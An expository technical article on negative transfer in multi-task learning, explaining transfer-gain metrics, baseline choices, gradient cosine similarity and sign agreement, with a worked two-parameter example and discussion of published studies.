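# Measuring interference between training objectives: gradient similarity, task affinity and transfer matrices

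## What negative transfer is and how it is scored

Negative transfer is the harm that training on one task does to a neural network's performance on another. The term is common in multi-task learning, where researchers train a single network on several tasks at once, hoping that what it learns for one will help with the rest. This often works, but the network may do worse on some tasks than a separate network trained only on that task would. Because large training runs are expensive, researchers want to predict when this will happen. The problem is widespread because modern networks rarely train on one task alone, as Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella note in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026). For example, developers train language models both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and training for either objective could make a model worse at the other.

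### Losses, gradients and shared parameters

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on a task. For a network that estimates the distance to each point in a photograph, the loss might be the average gap between the estimated and true distances, with zero meaning a perfect answer.

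The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Read as an arrow in the space of all parameters, the gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore takes a small step the opposite way, computes the gradient afresh, and repeats this many thousands of times. With θ for the parameters and η for the step size (the "learning rate"), one step is

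$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

In the simplest multi-task design, all tasks share the same body of layers, and each task has a few output layers of its own. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Crawshaw, 2020) calls this design a shared trunk; other writers call the shared layers an encoder or backbone and the task-specific layers heads or decoders. For example, a network might estimate depth and detect edges in the same photograph. Its trunk extracts features from the image, and its two heads turn those features into a depth map and an edge map. The weights in the trunk are the shared parameters.

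Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' losses, which *CRLoMTL* (2026) gives in its standard form:

$$L(\theta) = w_1 L_1(\theta) + w_2 L_2(\theta) + \dots + w_T L_T(\theta)$$

The weights w set how much each task counts, and researchers typically leave them all at 1. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, each step updates the shared parameters using the weighted sum of the tasks' gradients. The output layers for depth are updated using only the depth loss, so any conflict between the tasks occurs in the shared parameters.

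### Transfer gain

To find out whether joint training helped a task, researchers train two networks, one on the task alone (the single-task baseline) and one jointly, and compare them on held-out data, meaning examples that neither network saw in training. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, express the difference as a share of the baseline's loss:

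$$\text{transfer gain} = \frac{L_{\text{alone}} - L_{\text{joint}}}{L_{\text{alone}}}$$

A positive transfer gain means that the task did better when trained jointly with other tasks than when trained alone. A transfer gain below zero is negative transfer. If the depth loss on held-out photographs is 0.20 for the single-task network and 0.25 for the joint one, the gain is (0.20 − 0.25)/0.20, or −25%. Each task in a joint run has its own gain, and one can be positive while another is negative.

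Not every paper uses this formula. *It's a Match!* (Azorin, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) divides by the joint loss instead, which would turn the −25% into −20%. The two versions always give the same sign, but they differ widely for large effects. The largest gain the paper reports is 78%, for edge detection trained together with predicting which way surfaces face; dividing by the single-task loss would make it 44%. Comparing gains across papers therefore requires checking which loss each one divides by.

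Other studies score accuracy rather than loss. *FairBranch* (2023) subtracts the single-task accuracy from the joint accuracy. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) takes the relative change on each task's own metric, flips the sign for metrics where lower is better, and averages over tasks. That average is convenient for ranking methods but poor for detecting negative transfer, because a 10% gain on one task cancels a 10% loss on another.

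### Compared with what?

Whether a transfer gain is positive or negative can depend on the baseline. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, made this point about transfer learning, the related practice of reusing data from one task to help with another. They argue that the fair comparison is between the same algorithm run with and without the extra data. If the baseline is instead the best possible single-task method, a difference between algorithms may be mistaken for an effect of the extra data. They add that the baseline gets stronger as the target task has more labelled data, so the same extra data can help a task with little labelled data and hurt one with a lot.

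Even with one algorithm throughout, the size of the baseline networks still has to be chosen. A network that handles four tasks could be compared with four single-task networks of the same size, which together need about four times the computation, or with four networks a quarter of the size, which together need about the same computation. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2020), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, made both comparisons on a set of computer-vision tasks. On average, the total loss of their four-task networks was 10.69% worse than that of full-size single-task networks and 4.86% better than that of quarter-size ones.

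Both figures are right, and they answer different questions. Equal total size suits an engineer with a fixed computing budget, such as the designer of a driverless car that must interpret a scene within milliseconds. Equal size per task comes closer to asking what a task gives up by sharing, though it is not a clean test of disagreement between tasks either, because the joint network has to fit four tasks into the room that each baseline has for one. Some of the 10.69% may be crowding. (Size also alters which tasks help which, so a gain measured on a small network need not hold for a large one.)

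The design and tuning of the baseline also matter. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes a network that diagnoses faults in machinery and estimates its remaining life. Its main comparison set the joint network against single-task networks with different encoders, which confounds the effect of joint training with that of design. Single-task networks with the same encoder scored slightly better than the joint network on every metric, with 85.01% accuracy in diagnosis against 84.12%. That difference is smaller than the joint network's variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of negative transfer, but the result does not support the claim that joint training made the network more accurate. *Dense Prediction Tasks* avoids this problem by giving every baseline the same backbone and tuning each one's training settings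 separately.

Whether a model does better or worse than a specialist can also depend on the scoring rule. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, tested language-model agents on errands in simulated apps, graded by hidden software tests. A specialist trained on medium-difficulty errands completed 13.7% of all errands in full, while two models made by merging the parameters of separate specialists completed 14.3% and 15.5%. But the specialist passed a higher average fraction of tests, 0.52 against 0.45 and 0.46 for the merged models. Merging is not joint training, and the merged models' lead on full completion was only one errand and three errands out of 168.

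Researchers also choose which data to hold out. Standley and colleagues used different buildings in their training and test photographs so that a network couldn't score well by memorising rooms. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) looked beyond average accuracy to accuracy on the group of examples where a model does worst. On one text dataset, adding a second training task raised that group's accuracy from 51.6% to 58.3%, with an uncertainty of about six points on each figure. When group labels were available for choosing the final model, the improvement shrank to about one point, from 67.4% to 68.5%. On a dataset of bird photographs, there was essentially no improvement with or without those labels. A transfer gain is therefore always relative to a particular baseline, metric and test set, all of which are missing from a bare statement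 that two tasks "interfere".

### Three meanings of interference

The word "interference" causes further trouble, because people use it for at least three different things.

- **Opposed gradients.** At a given training step, a small move that lowers one task's loss raises another's. The usual sign, as in *CRLoMTL*, is a negative inner product between the two gradients. This is a fact about one point in parameter space, and a few steps later it may no longer hold.
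- **A higher final training loss.** When joint training has finished, the network fits a task's training examples less well than the single-task baseline does.
- **Worse held-out performance.** The joint network does worse than the baseline on new examples.

Negative transfer means only worse held-out performance, but the literature uses the term loosely. Crawshaw treats "destructive interference" as another name for it, and *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) does the same with "negative interference", in a sentence about conflicting gradients. Crawshaw also describes a network module that made opposed gradients less frequent and takes this to imply less negative transfer. That may well be right, but it infers performance on new data from what happens in a single training step, so it needs to be checked by measuring that performance. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*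 (2025) is more careful and lists gradient interference as one contributor to negative transfer, alongside tasks that need different internal representations and tasks with very unequal amounts of data.

Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, formally split a model's error on the whole population of examples into an optimisation error, which is how far training fell short on the training data, and a generalisation error, which is the gap between the training data and the population. They separately analyse how well an algorithm works around conflicting gradients, and find that improving this can increase the generalisation error. In experiments, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, found that the amount of gradient conflict barely predicts held-out accuracy.

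Negative transfer can even occur between tasks that agree completely about the best parameters. Milanesio and colleagues study a network that learns a main task and an auxiliary task, where the same parameters are optimal for both and the training labels contain random noise. The main loss has weight 1 and the auxiliary loss has weight β. For a linear network and a small learning rate, they derive the main task's error relative to training on it alone:

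$$\frac{\text{error with auxiliary task}}{\text{error alone}} = 1 - \rho^2\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{1+\beta}$$

Here ρ measures how closely related the two tasks are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For related tasks, any β between 0 and 1 lowers the error. The best value is √2 − 1, about 0.41, which reduces the error by 17% when the tasks are identical. The benefit disappears at β = 1, and above that the auxiliary task raises the error. With β = 2 and identical tasks, the error is two-thirds higher than without the auxiliary task. A heavier auxiliary loss makes each step larger, so noise in the labels moves the parameters further from the optimum. Negative transfer can therefore come from a bad choice of weight alone, since the two objectives do not conflict in this setting.

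### A two-parameter example

Real networks have too many parameters to picture, so it helps to have a case that fits on a sheet of graph paper. Take a model with just two parameters, x and y, both of them shared. Loss A is half the squared distance from the point (x, y) to (1, 0), and loss B is half the squared distance to (−1, 0):

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-1)^2 + y^2\right], \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x+1)^2 + y^2\right]$$

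Trained alone, each objective reaches a loss of 0 at its own target. Joint training can't bring both losses to 0 because the targets are different points. With equal weights, the average loss is ½(x² + y² + 1), which is lowest at (0, 0), midway between the targets, where each loss is 0.5.

If joint training starts at (0, 10), far above both targets, the gradient of A is (−1, 10) and the gradient of B is (1, 10). The horizontal parts cancel and the vertical parts agree. The same happens all along the y axis, so joint descent runs straight down it to (0, 0). Both losses start at 50.5 and fall throughout. At (0, 0), neither loss can be lowered further without raising the other.

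The example has no data, so training loss and held-out loss are the same, and it has no separate output layers for the two objectives. The relative formula for transfer gain also fails because it would divide by the single-task loss, which is zero. Negative transfer therefore has to be measured as a plain difference in loss, which is 0.5 for each objective. The example is still useful because anyone can work out the outcome in advance and check a proposed measurement against it.

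Nobody knows the outcome for a real network in advance, and finding it directly means training on each combination of tasks. Five tasks form 31 possible groups, and Standley and colleagues trained a network for every one of them. Twenty tasks form more than a million groups, so researchers want measurements that take less compute. We can ask whether each measurement predicts the final harm to each task, and whether it can distinguish lasting harm, like the 0.5 at the origin, from a conflict that further training would resolve.

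## Cosine similarity between gradients

The cheapest way to look for interference is to compare the two objectives' gradients at one point in training. The cosine of the angle between these two arrows in the space of shared parameters measures how far they agree. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. With g_A and g_B for the gradients of losses A and B,

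$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two gradients is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product multiplies the gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths makes the cosine depend only on the angle between the gradients, not on their size. Computing it requires a separate gradient for each objective, which takes far less compute than training another network.

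### From the angle to the change in loss

The dot product matters because it approximates what a training step for one objective does to the other's loss. A step for A moves the parameters by −ηg_A. For a small enough move, the change in B's loss is the dot product of B's gradient with that move:

$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

A step for A also lowers B's loss if the dot product is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. The formula is symmetric, so a step for B has the same approximate effect on A's loss. The formula omits terms in η² and higher, which depend on the curvature of B's loss.

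Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models*, tested the approximation on a model that both answers questions about images and generates images from text. They took a training step for image generation and compared the actual change in the question-answering loss with the predicted change. The correlation was 0.84, so the approximation works fairly well for a single step in a real network.

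In the two-parameter example, the gradients on the vertical axis are (−1, y) for A and (1, y) for B, so their cosine is (y² − 1)/(y² + 1). The table shows how a step of size 0.1 for A changes B's loss as joint training moves down that axis.

| Point | Dot product | Cosine | Predicted change in B | Actual change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 99 | 0.98 | −9.9 | −9.395 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.01 |
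| (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.105 |

The gradients of the two objectives point in almost the same direction at the start, with a cosine of 0.98, and in opposite directions at the end, with a cosine of −1. The −1 at the origin is unavoidable because joint training with equal weights stops where the two gradients cancel. The cosine also ignores the gradients' lengths. The values 0.98 and −1 are similar in size, but the step for A lowers B's loss in the top row of the table by almost a hundred times as much as it raises it in the bottom row. At (0, 1) the gradients are at right angles, but the step for A still raises B's loss slightly because of curvature, which the formula leaves out.

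Many studies report the cosine averaged over training, which can hide how it changes. Suppose joint training minimizes the average of the two losses with a step size of 0.1. The cosine turns negative after 22 steps. Its average over the first 44 readings is about 0.02, which suggests that the objectives are unrelated, even though the last of those readings is −0.98. The average would be clearly positive over a shorter run and clearly negative over a longer one.

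### Choices that change the number

Researchers can compute the cosine over all the shared parameters or over one layer at a time, and this choice can affect how closely it tracks transfer between tasks. In *GradSim*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model to judge the sentiment of posts in 12 African languages, treating each language as a task. They compared the cosines from different layers with the measured transfer between languages. The correlation with transfer was 0.70 for the final classification layer but only about 0.45 in the lower half of the network. The cosines in the lower half mostly tracked how similar the languages were in features such as grammar and sound, with a correlation of about 0.85.

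*Objective Soups* (2025), a method for training multilingual speech models, uses the cosines at each layer to decide where to intervene. It averages the cosine over only the pairs of tasks whose cosine is negative, and counts a layer as conflicting if that average is below zero. An average of negative numbers is always negative, so one slightly opposed pair is enough to mark the whole layer as conflicting.

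When each objective has its own data, the gradients may differ because the inputs differ. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) raises this problem for tasks measured on different molecules.

The cosine also depends on the training step at which it is measured. It drifts from agreement to opposition in the table, and it becomes unstable when either gradient is very short. In the two-parameter example, it is 1 at (1.01, 0) and −1 at (0.99, 0), because these points lie on either side of A's target, where A's gradient is tiny and changes sign while B's barely changes. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) reports similar behaviour in networks of adjustable resistors that learn one task and then another. As the second task went from identical to opposite, the gradients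 went from aligned to opposed and the network forgot more of the first task. The cosine varied more between those extremes, partly because one of the gradients could be small.

Finally, the optimizer usually modifies the raw gradient before updating the network. Adam, a very common optimizer, averages recent gradients and divides each parameter's entry by its recent typical size. At (0, 10) in the two-parameter example, if the typical sizes are 1 horizontally and 10 vertically, the rescaled updates are (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the cosine between them is 0 rather than 0.98. The effect of a step for A on B's loss depends on A's rescaled update and B's raw gradient. Their cosine is 0.63, so neither 0 nor 0.98 is quite the right figure for predicting that effect.

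The averaging causes a further mismatch, because the update lags behind the current gradients. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) studies this with a simplified model that represents the lag as noise and leaves out the rescaling. In that model, the average cosine between the optimizer's output and the tasks' gradients falls rapidly towards zero as the tasks conflict more strongly. A longer lag, more tasks and fewer parameters all make the alignment worse. The optimizer may therefore take a conflicting step even when the gradient it receives is conflict-free.

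### Batch noise and the chance level

Nobody computes the gradient over all possible data. Training uses a batch, a small sample of examples, and the batch gradient is the true gradient plus noise. If the two objectives use independent batches, the noise averages out of the dot product, since an error in one gradient is as likely to agree with the other gradient as to oppose it. It doesn't average out of the lengths. Noise makes both arrows longer, which enlarges the bottom of the fraction and pulls the cosine towards zero. Let r be the variance of the noise, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Then, approximately,

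$$\text{measured cosine} \approx \frac{\text{true cosine}}{\sqrt{(1 + r_A)(1 + r_B)}}$$

If r is 10 for both objectives, the denominator is 11, and a true cosine of −0.5 is measured as about −0.045. A researcher could easily conclude from this that the objectives hardly interact. Larger batches reduce the problem because the noise variance is inversely proportional to batch size. With ten times as many examples, r is 1 and the measured cosine is −0.25.

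A simple check is to compute the cosine between gradients from two independent batches for the same objective. Without noise it would be 1, and with r = 10 it is about 1/11, or 0.09. Dividing the measured cosine between the objectives by the geometric mean of their two self-cosines recovers the true value, which in this example is −0.045/0.09 = −0.5. This correction no longer works if both objectives use the same batch, because their errors may be correlated and could shift the measured cosine in either direction.

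Whether a cosine of −0.045 is distinguishable from zero depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is 0.1 for 100 dimensions, 0.01 for 10,000 and about 0.00005 for 375 million. A cosine of −0.045 is well within the range expected by chance in 100 dimensions, but it is 4.5 standard deviations from zero in 10,000. Real gradients tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, so their effective number of dimensions is smaller than the parameter count, and chance alone produces larger cosines than the parameter count would suggest.

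In a large network, even a cosine close to zero can be evidence of conflict, but its size may be a poor measure of how strong the conflict is.

### Switching an auxiliary loss on and off

An early use of the cosine was to control an auxiliary loss, which is included only to help with a main task. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) proposed updating the shared parameters at each step with the sum of the main and auxiliary gradients if their cosine is zero or above, and with the main gradient alone otherwise. The paper also describes a version that multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine, but most of the experiments use the unweighted rule because noise disturbs the sign of the cosine less than its value.

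The switch uses the auxiliary gradient only when its dot product with the main gradient is non-negative, so the combined step still reduces the main loss. With exact gradients and small enough steps, training provably converges to a point where the gradient of the main loss is zero. The proof does not cover how fast training converges, and Du and colleagues constructed a case in which the auxiliary loss slows training despite the switch, by moving the parameters into a flat region.

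In the paper's first experiment, the main and auxiliary tasks were each to recognise a different class of photograph. Pairs of similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, had higher cosines than dissimilar pairs, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, whose cosines were mostly negative. For the dissimilar pairs, ordinary joint training was less accurate than single-task training throughout. The switch eventually recovered single-task accuracy, but it didn't block the harmful auxiliary loss until around step 15,000, which the paper attributes partly to noisy cosines.

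A second experiment used handwritten digits, with rotated copies of the images as the auxiliary task. At a rotation of 135 degrees, the error on upright digits was 2.11% for single-task training, 2.50% for joint training and 2.37% with the switch, so the switch removed only about a third of the error added by joint training. At 45 degrees, the corresponding errors were 2.15%, 2.36% and 2.10%, so the switch removed all of the added error.

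In the most revealing test, an agent had to find rewards on a grid of squares, with guidance from a teacher that had learned on a slightly different grid. The teacher's grid had rewards of 5 and 10 points, and the new one had only the 5-point rewards, so the teacher's advice was partly out of date. After 10,000 steps, the agent averaged slightly over 1 point when it learned from rewards alone, about 1 point when the teacher's advice was added at every step, and 3 points with the switch. But when Du and colleagues supplied a perfect teacher, the switch did worse than adding the two losses, because noise in the cosine made the agent reject good advice.

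The paper's Atari experiments dealt with the noise by smoothing the cosine over roughly a thousand steps and turning the teacher off when the cosine fell below 0.01 or 0.02. A simulation addressed the worry that cosines must vanish in high dimensions. Two noisy copies of the same vector kept a clearly positive cosine however many dimensions there were. The paper attributes this to the noise terms cancelling, which is true of the dot product, but the noise still lengthens both vectors, so the cosine settles at a value below 1.

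Du and colleagues acknowledged that a cosine of 1 does not show that an auxiliary task is useful, since adding a gradient in the same direction only makes the step larger. They also noted that a negative cosine at one step does not prove that the auxiliary loss will slow training overall. *GTA* (2025), a method for training language models to classify text, still uses the cosine. It combines a supervised loss with a reinforcement-learning loss and keeps only the latter when the cosine between their gradients is negative.

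### Gradient Vaccine

The most thorough early study of gradient cosines in a large network came from machine translation. *Gradient Vaccine* (Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2020) trained translation models with 375 million parameters, all shared between languages, on more than 8 billion sentence pairs covering 25 languages. One model translated from every language into English and another from English into every language. Each language pair counted as a task.

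Their measurements avoided some of the problems above. Every 1,000 training steps, they computed each task's gradient on the same 3,000 sentences, available in all 25 languages, so differences in meaning could not account for the results. They then averaged the cosines over all checkpoints.

Gradient cosines were highest between languages from the same family. The European languages formed one large block, with the Slavic languages as a tighter block inside it. Similarity to the Western European languages declined gradually from West Slavic to South Slavic to East Slavic. The model received no information about language families, so the cosines clearly reflected something real about the tasks.

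Gradients became more similar from the bottom layers to the top for translation into English, and less similar for translation out of English. The paper attributes this to the top layers producing the output, which is always English in the first case and could be any of 25 languages in the second. During training, the cosine for English to French and English to Hindi went from positive to negative in the first layer of the decoder (the half of the network that writes the translation) and from negative to positive in the first layer of the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence). Averaging over the whole network would largely cancel these trends.

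Wang and colleagues next tested whether the cosine was related to translation quality. They trained a set of models, each on English to French plus English to one other language, with the same sampling strategy. The models with higher cosines between the two tasks scored better on English to French, as measured by BLEU, which rates how closely a translation matches a human one. This is direct evidence linking the cosine to a final outcome, but it is a correlation among a few models for one target task. The cosines also came from the same models whose quality they were used to explain, so they took no less computation to obtain than the BLEU scores.

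Other comparisons showed the same pattern. Translation out of English is the harder direction and had lower cosines, with Nepali in conflict with most languages outside its family. Models trained on batches of 125,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) had lower cosines than models trained on batches of 500,000, and larger batches often give better translations. If the cosines for both models came from the fixed set of 3,000 sentences, the training batches could not have added noise to the measurement itself, so the smaller batches must have led the model to a different region of parameter space.

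The paper's namesake method is designed to raise the cosine. It keeps a running average of the cosine for each pair of tasks in each layer, and when the current value falls below that average, it adds some of the second task's gradient to the first task's. Gradient surgery, an earlier method, acts only when the cosine is negative, which was rare for many of these language pairs. In a smaller test with four languages, the average BLEU score for translation out of English was 22.48 with ordinary joint training, 22.65 with gradient surgery and 23.89 with the new method.

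For French alone, the score rose from 37.24 to 39.27. A model trained only on English and French scored 41.80, so making the gradients more similar removed less than half of the negative transfer. The paper suggests that limited capacity explains the remaining gap in its larger models. Limited capacity is the crowding problem from the comparison of single-task baselines, and gradient cosines do not directly measure it.

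### A hard case: metal alloys

Negative transfer can be severe even when the cosine between two tasks' gradients is near zero. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* trained a network to predict an alloy's electrical resistivity, its hardness and whether it forms a glass-like solid. Joint training reduced the share of variance it explained from 0.897 to 0.842 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.724 for hardness. Yet the average cosine between the gradients for resistivity and hardness was −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028.

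The average cosine is less than a hundredth of the spread, so it provides no evidence of conflict, although the paper treats it as a slight conflict that helps to explain the damage. Near-zero cosines also accompanied improvement. The other two pairs of tasks both had cosines of 0.002, and one version of the joint network detected 72% of glass-forming alloys, up from 62% for the single-task network.

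Noise is one possible reason the measured cosines centred on zero. The training set had 36,670 examples for resistivity and only 560 for hardness, and each batch held 32 examples. If the batches were random, they contained about half a hardness example on average, so many had none and most of the rest had just one. A gradient from a single example is extremely noisy, and that noise could make a substantial true cosine appear close to zero. Real conflicts at some steps may also have cancelled real agreement at others. Gradient surgery, which acts only on negative cosines, greatly improved the hardness predictions, and the paper takes this as confirmation of conflict. However, about half of the cosines would be negative by chance, and gradient surgery would act on those too.

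Opposed gradients may also have had little to do with the harm. With the resistivity data cut to 1,000 examples, the network explained 0.830 of the variance in hardness, about as much as the single-task network. It explained 0.866 with 5,000 examples and only 0.668 with the full dataset. The two properties and the physics behind them stayed the same, so most of the difference came from the amount of resistivity data. Curvature is one possible explanation. As the step from (0, 1) showed, a step at right angles to another task's gradient can still raise that task's loss a little. A network that takes thousands of resistivity steps for every few hardness steps could raise the hardness loss a lot, even if the cosine were never negative.

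(The paper's abstract gives an angle of 66–75° between the gradients, which sounds like a measured conflict. It comes from comparing two idealised formulas for material properties, and no network was involved. An angle of 66° would in any case be a cosine of about 0.4, which means mild agreement.)

### Measurements in larger models

Negative cosines seem to be less common in language models with around a billion parameters. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on English text from six sources. The cosines started high and declined during training, but they seldom fell below −0.1 between languages and stayed mostly positive between the English sources. Li and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict is rare in training large language models, so methods designed to remove it have little to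 remove.

That conclusion is reasonable for general text, where every task is to predict the next word, but a measured cosine of −0.1 may reflect a much stronger conflict that noise has shrunk. The paper's formal definition of conflict is also more lenient than a comparison between tasks, because it compares each task's gradient with the gradient of the total loss. In the two-parameter example, the total gradient on the vertical axis is (0, 2y), and its dot product with either task's gradient is 2y², which is never negative. By that definition the two objectives never conflict on this axis, even at the origin, where their cosine is −1.

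Conflict appears when the tasks are less alike. In Zhang and Tang's model, the cosine between the gradients for answering questions about images and for generating images was mostly negative after the first phase of training and averaged −0.13. When they broke the dot product down into contributions from pairs of tokens, one from each task, about 68% of the pairs opposed each other and 32% agreed, so the contributions partly cancelled. The conflict also depended on the architecture. When they let the model see later tokens as well as earlier ones, with the same parameters and data, the average cosine moved to −0.07.

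The jointly trained model scored about 1% to 6% lower than single-task models on all five benchmarks, though the smallest drop may be due to chance. On at least four of the five, its scores are identical to those the paper lists for the publicly released model it built on. If the joint model was that released model, the single-task models may have had extra training, in which case some of the gap would not come from conflict between tasks.

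*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives reason not to treat a high cosine as evidence that tasks are compatible. The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and coding, using either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for its own answers. They compared the total change in the parameters over whole single-task runs, rather than gradients at one step. For supervised fine-tuning, the cosines between tasks ranged from about 0.1 to 1 in absolute value, and some were negative. For reinforcement learning, they averaged about 0.00001.

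Supervised fine-tuning transferred worse than reinforcement learning despite its higher gradient cosines, so a high cosine did not indicate compatible tasks here. Supervised training on mathematics alone cut accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 15%, while reinforcement learning on mathematics raised it to 33%. When the model learned the four tasks one after another, supervised fine-tuning lowered average accuracy by 23% relative to the starting model, while reinforcement learning raised it by 25%.

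Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the near-perpendicular updates of reinforcement learning. Random directions in 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00003 in magnitude, so those updates were no more alike than random ones would be. But the supervised updates were also about 250 times as long (7.4 against 0.03). Cosine similarity ignores length, and the much shorter reinforcement learning updates should disturb other tasks less at almost any angle.

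Gradients can also have a high cosine similarity while pushing some parameters in opposite directions. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained language models on several paraphrases of each instruction and compared the gradients from the different wordings. The cosines were consistently positive and fairly high, as expected for versions of the same task, but for 57% of the parameters, at least two of the wordings pushed in opposite directions.

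## Sign agreement between gradients

The gradients from Sadrieh's paraphrased instructions had fairly high cosines but still pushed many individual parameters in opposite directions. Comparing signs can detect this, but "sign agreement" can refer to two statistics. The first is the sign of the two gradients' dot product, which indicates whether a small step for one objective would lower the other's loss. The second is the share of individual parameters on which both gradients have the same sign, which can be low even when the dot product is strongly positive. From here on, "sign agreement" means the share of parameters.

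### Sign stiffness

For a single pair of gradients, the sign of the dot product adds nothing to the cosine, which always has the same sign. It becomes useful as an average over many pairs. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, asked whether a small training step on one example lowers the loss on another, and averaged the answer in two ways:

$$S_{\text{sign}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{sign}(g_1 \cdot g_2)\right], \qquad S_{\cos} = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(g_1, g_2)\right]$$

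Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two examples, and E is the average over pairs. Sign stiffness is the share of pairs that help each other minus the share that hurt each other. If 80% help and 20% hurt, it is 0.6, regardless of the size of the effects. If every pair had a cosine of 0.01, sign stiffness would be 1 and cosine stiffness would be 0.01.

Fort and colleagues found sign stiffness more informative between classes and cosine stiffness more useful within a class. This is probably because gradients from different classes align only weakly, so their cosines are all small. Within a class, nearly every pair of gradients may agree, so sign stiffness stays close to its maximum and barely varies.

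They trained image classifiers, froze the weights at various stages, and computed a separate gradient for each of about 500 images, or about 3,000 for a dataset with 100 classes. Early in training on pictures of clothing, a gradient step on one image helped other images of the same class but had no consistent effect on images of other classes. Stiffness between classes then rose as the network learned. Once the network began to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero, even between training images of the same class.

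On the 100-class dataset, stiffness was higher between classes from the same broad category, and it also separated living from non-living things. The network's training labels included neither grouping. Like the language-family result in the translation study, this suggests that gradient alignment reflects real similarity.

Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Stiffness between the classes started below zero and rose towards it, so the early conflict faded. However, steps can still affect other examples when sign stiffness is zero, because it is also zero when half of the pairs help and half hurt. The study compared examples within one task and didn't train a separate network for each class, so it can't show whether negative stiffness leads to negative transfer.

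### Counting parameters

The two-parameter example shows how far sign agreement can differ from the cosine. At (0, 10), the gradients are (−1, 10) for A and (1, 10) for B. Their signs agree on y but not on x, so sign agreement is one out of two, although the cosine is 0.98. The conflict on x remains when training reaches the origin. Sign agreement reveals it at the first step, but the cosine barely reflects it because the shared y components are much larger.

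This success depends on the choice of axes. Suppose we rotate the model's axes by 45 degrees, using (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2 as the parameters. The gradients become about (6.4, 7.8) for A and (7.8, 6.4) for B, so their signs agree on both parameters. The losses, the dot product and the cosine don't change.

| Point | Cosine | Agreement on original axes | Agreement on rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|
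| (0, 10) | 0.98 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| (0, 2) | 0.6 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.6 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

On the original axes, sign agreement stays at one half as y falls, until the origin, where the vertical entries become zero. On the rotated axes, it drops from full agreement to none at y = 1, where the cosine also changes sign. Sign agreement can therefore reveal a small conflict between gradients that share a large component, but only if the conflict lies along particular parameters.

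Sign agreement also ignores magnitude. At (0, 10), it would still be one half if the horizontal entries were −0.001 and 0.001, a conflict far too small to matter.

In a large network, much of the sign agreement may simply restate the cosine. Khan, Kumar R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, use a formula for the agreement to expect between two vectors with cosine c if their entries follow a normal distribution:

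$$\text{expected sign agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}$$

This gives 50% for a cosine of 0, 67% for 0.5 and 94% for 0.98. A measured agreement adds information only to the extent that it differs from this figure, as it does at (0, 10). Sign disagreements are common among several gradients even when the cosines are high. For three gradients with a cosine of 0.5 between each pair, the same assumption implies a sign disagreement on half of the parameters, which makes Sadrieh's figure of 57% less surprising.

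Batch noise pulls sign agreement towards 50%, just as it pulls the cosine towards zero. A true cosine of −0.5 corresponds to 33% agreement. If noise shrinks the measured cosine to −0.045, the expected agreement is 48.6%, which is easy to mistake for the 50% expected by chance.

### Signs and the optimizer

Counting signs is still useful because common optimizers rescale each parameter separately. On its first step, Adam moves every parameter with a non-zero gradient by almost exactly the same distance, in a direction that depends only on the gradient's sign, so a parameter with a tiny gradient counts as much as one with a large gradient. If two objectives have sign agreement a, the cosine between their first Adam updates is 2a − 1. At (0, 10) that is 0, which is why the rescaled updates there were at right angles.

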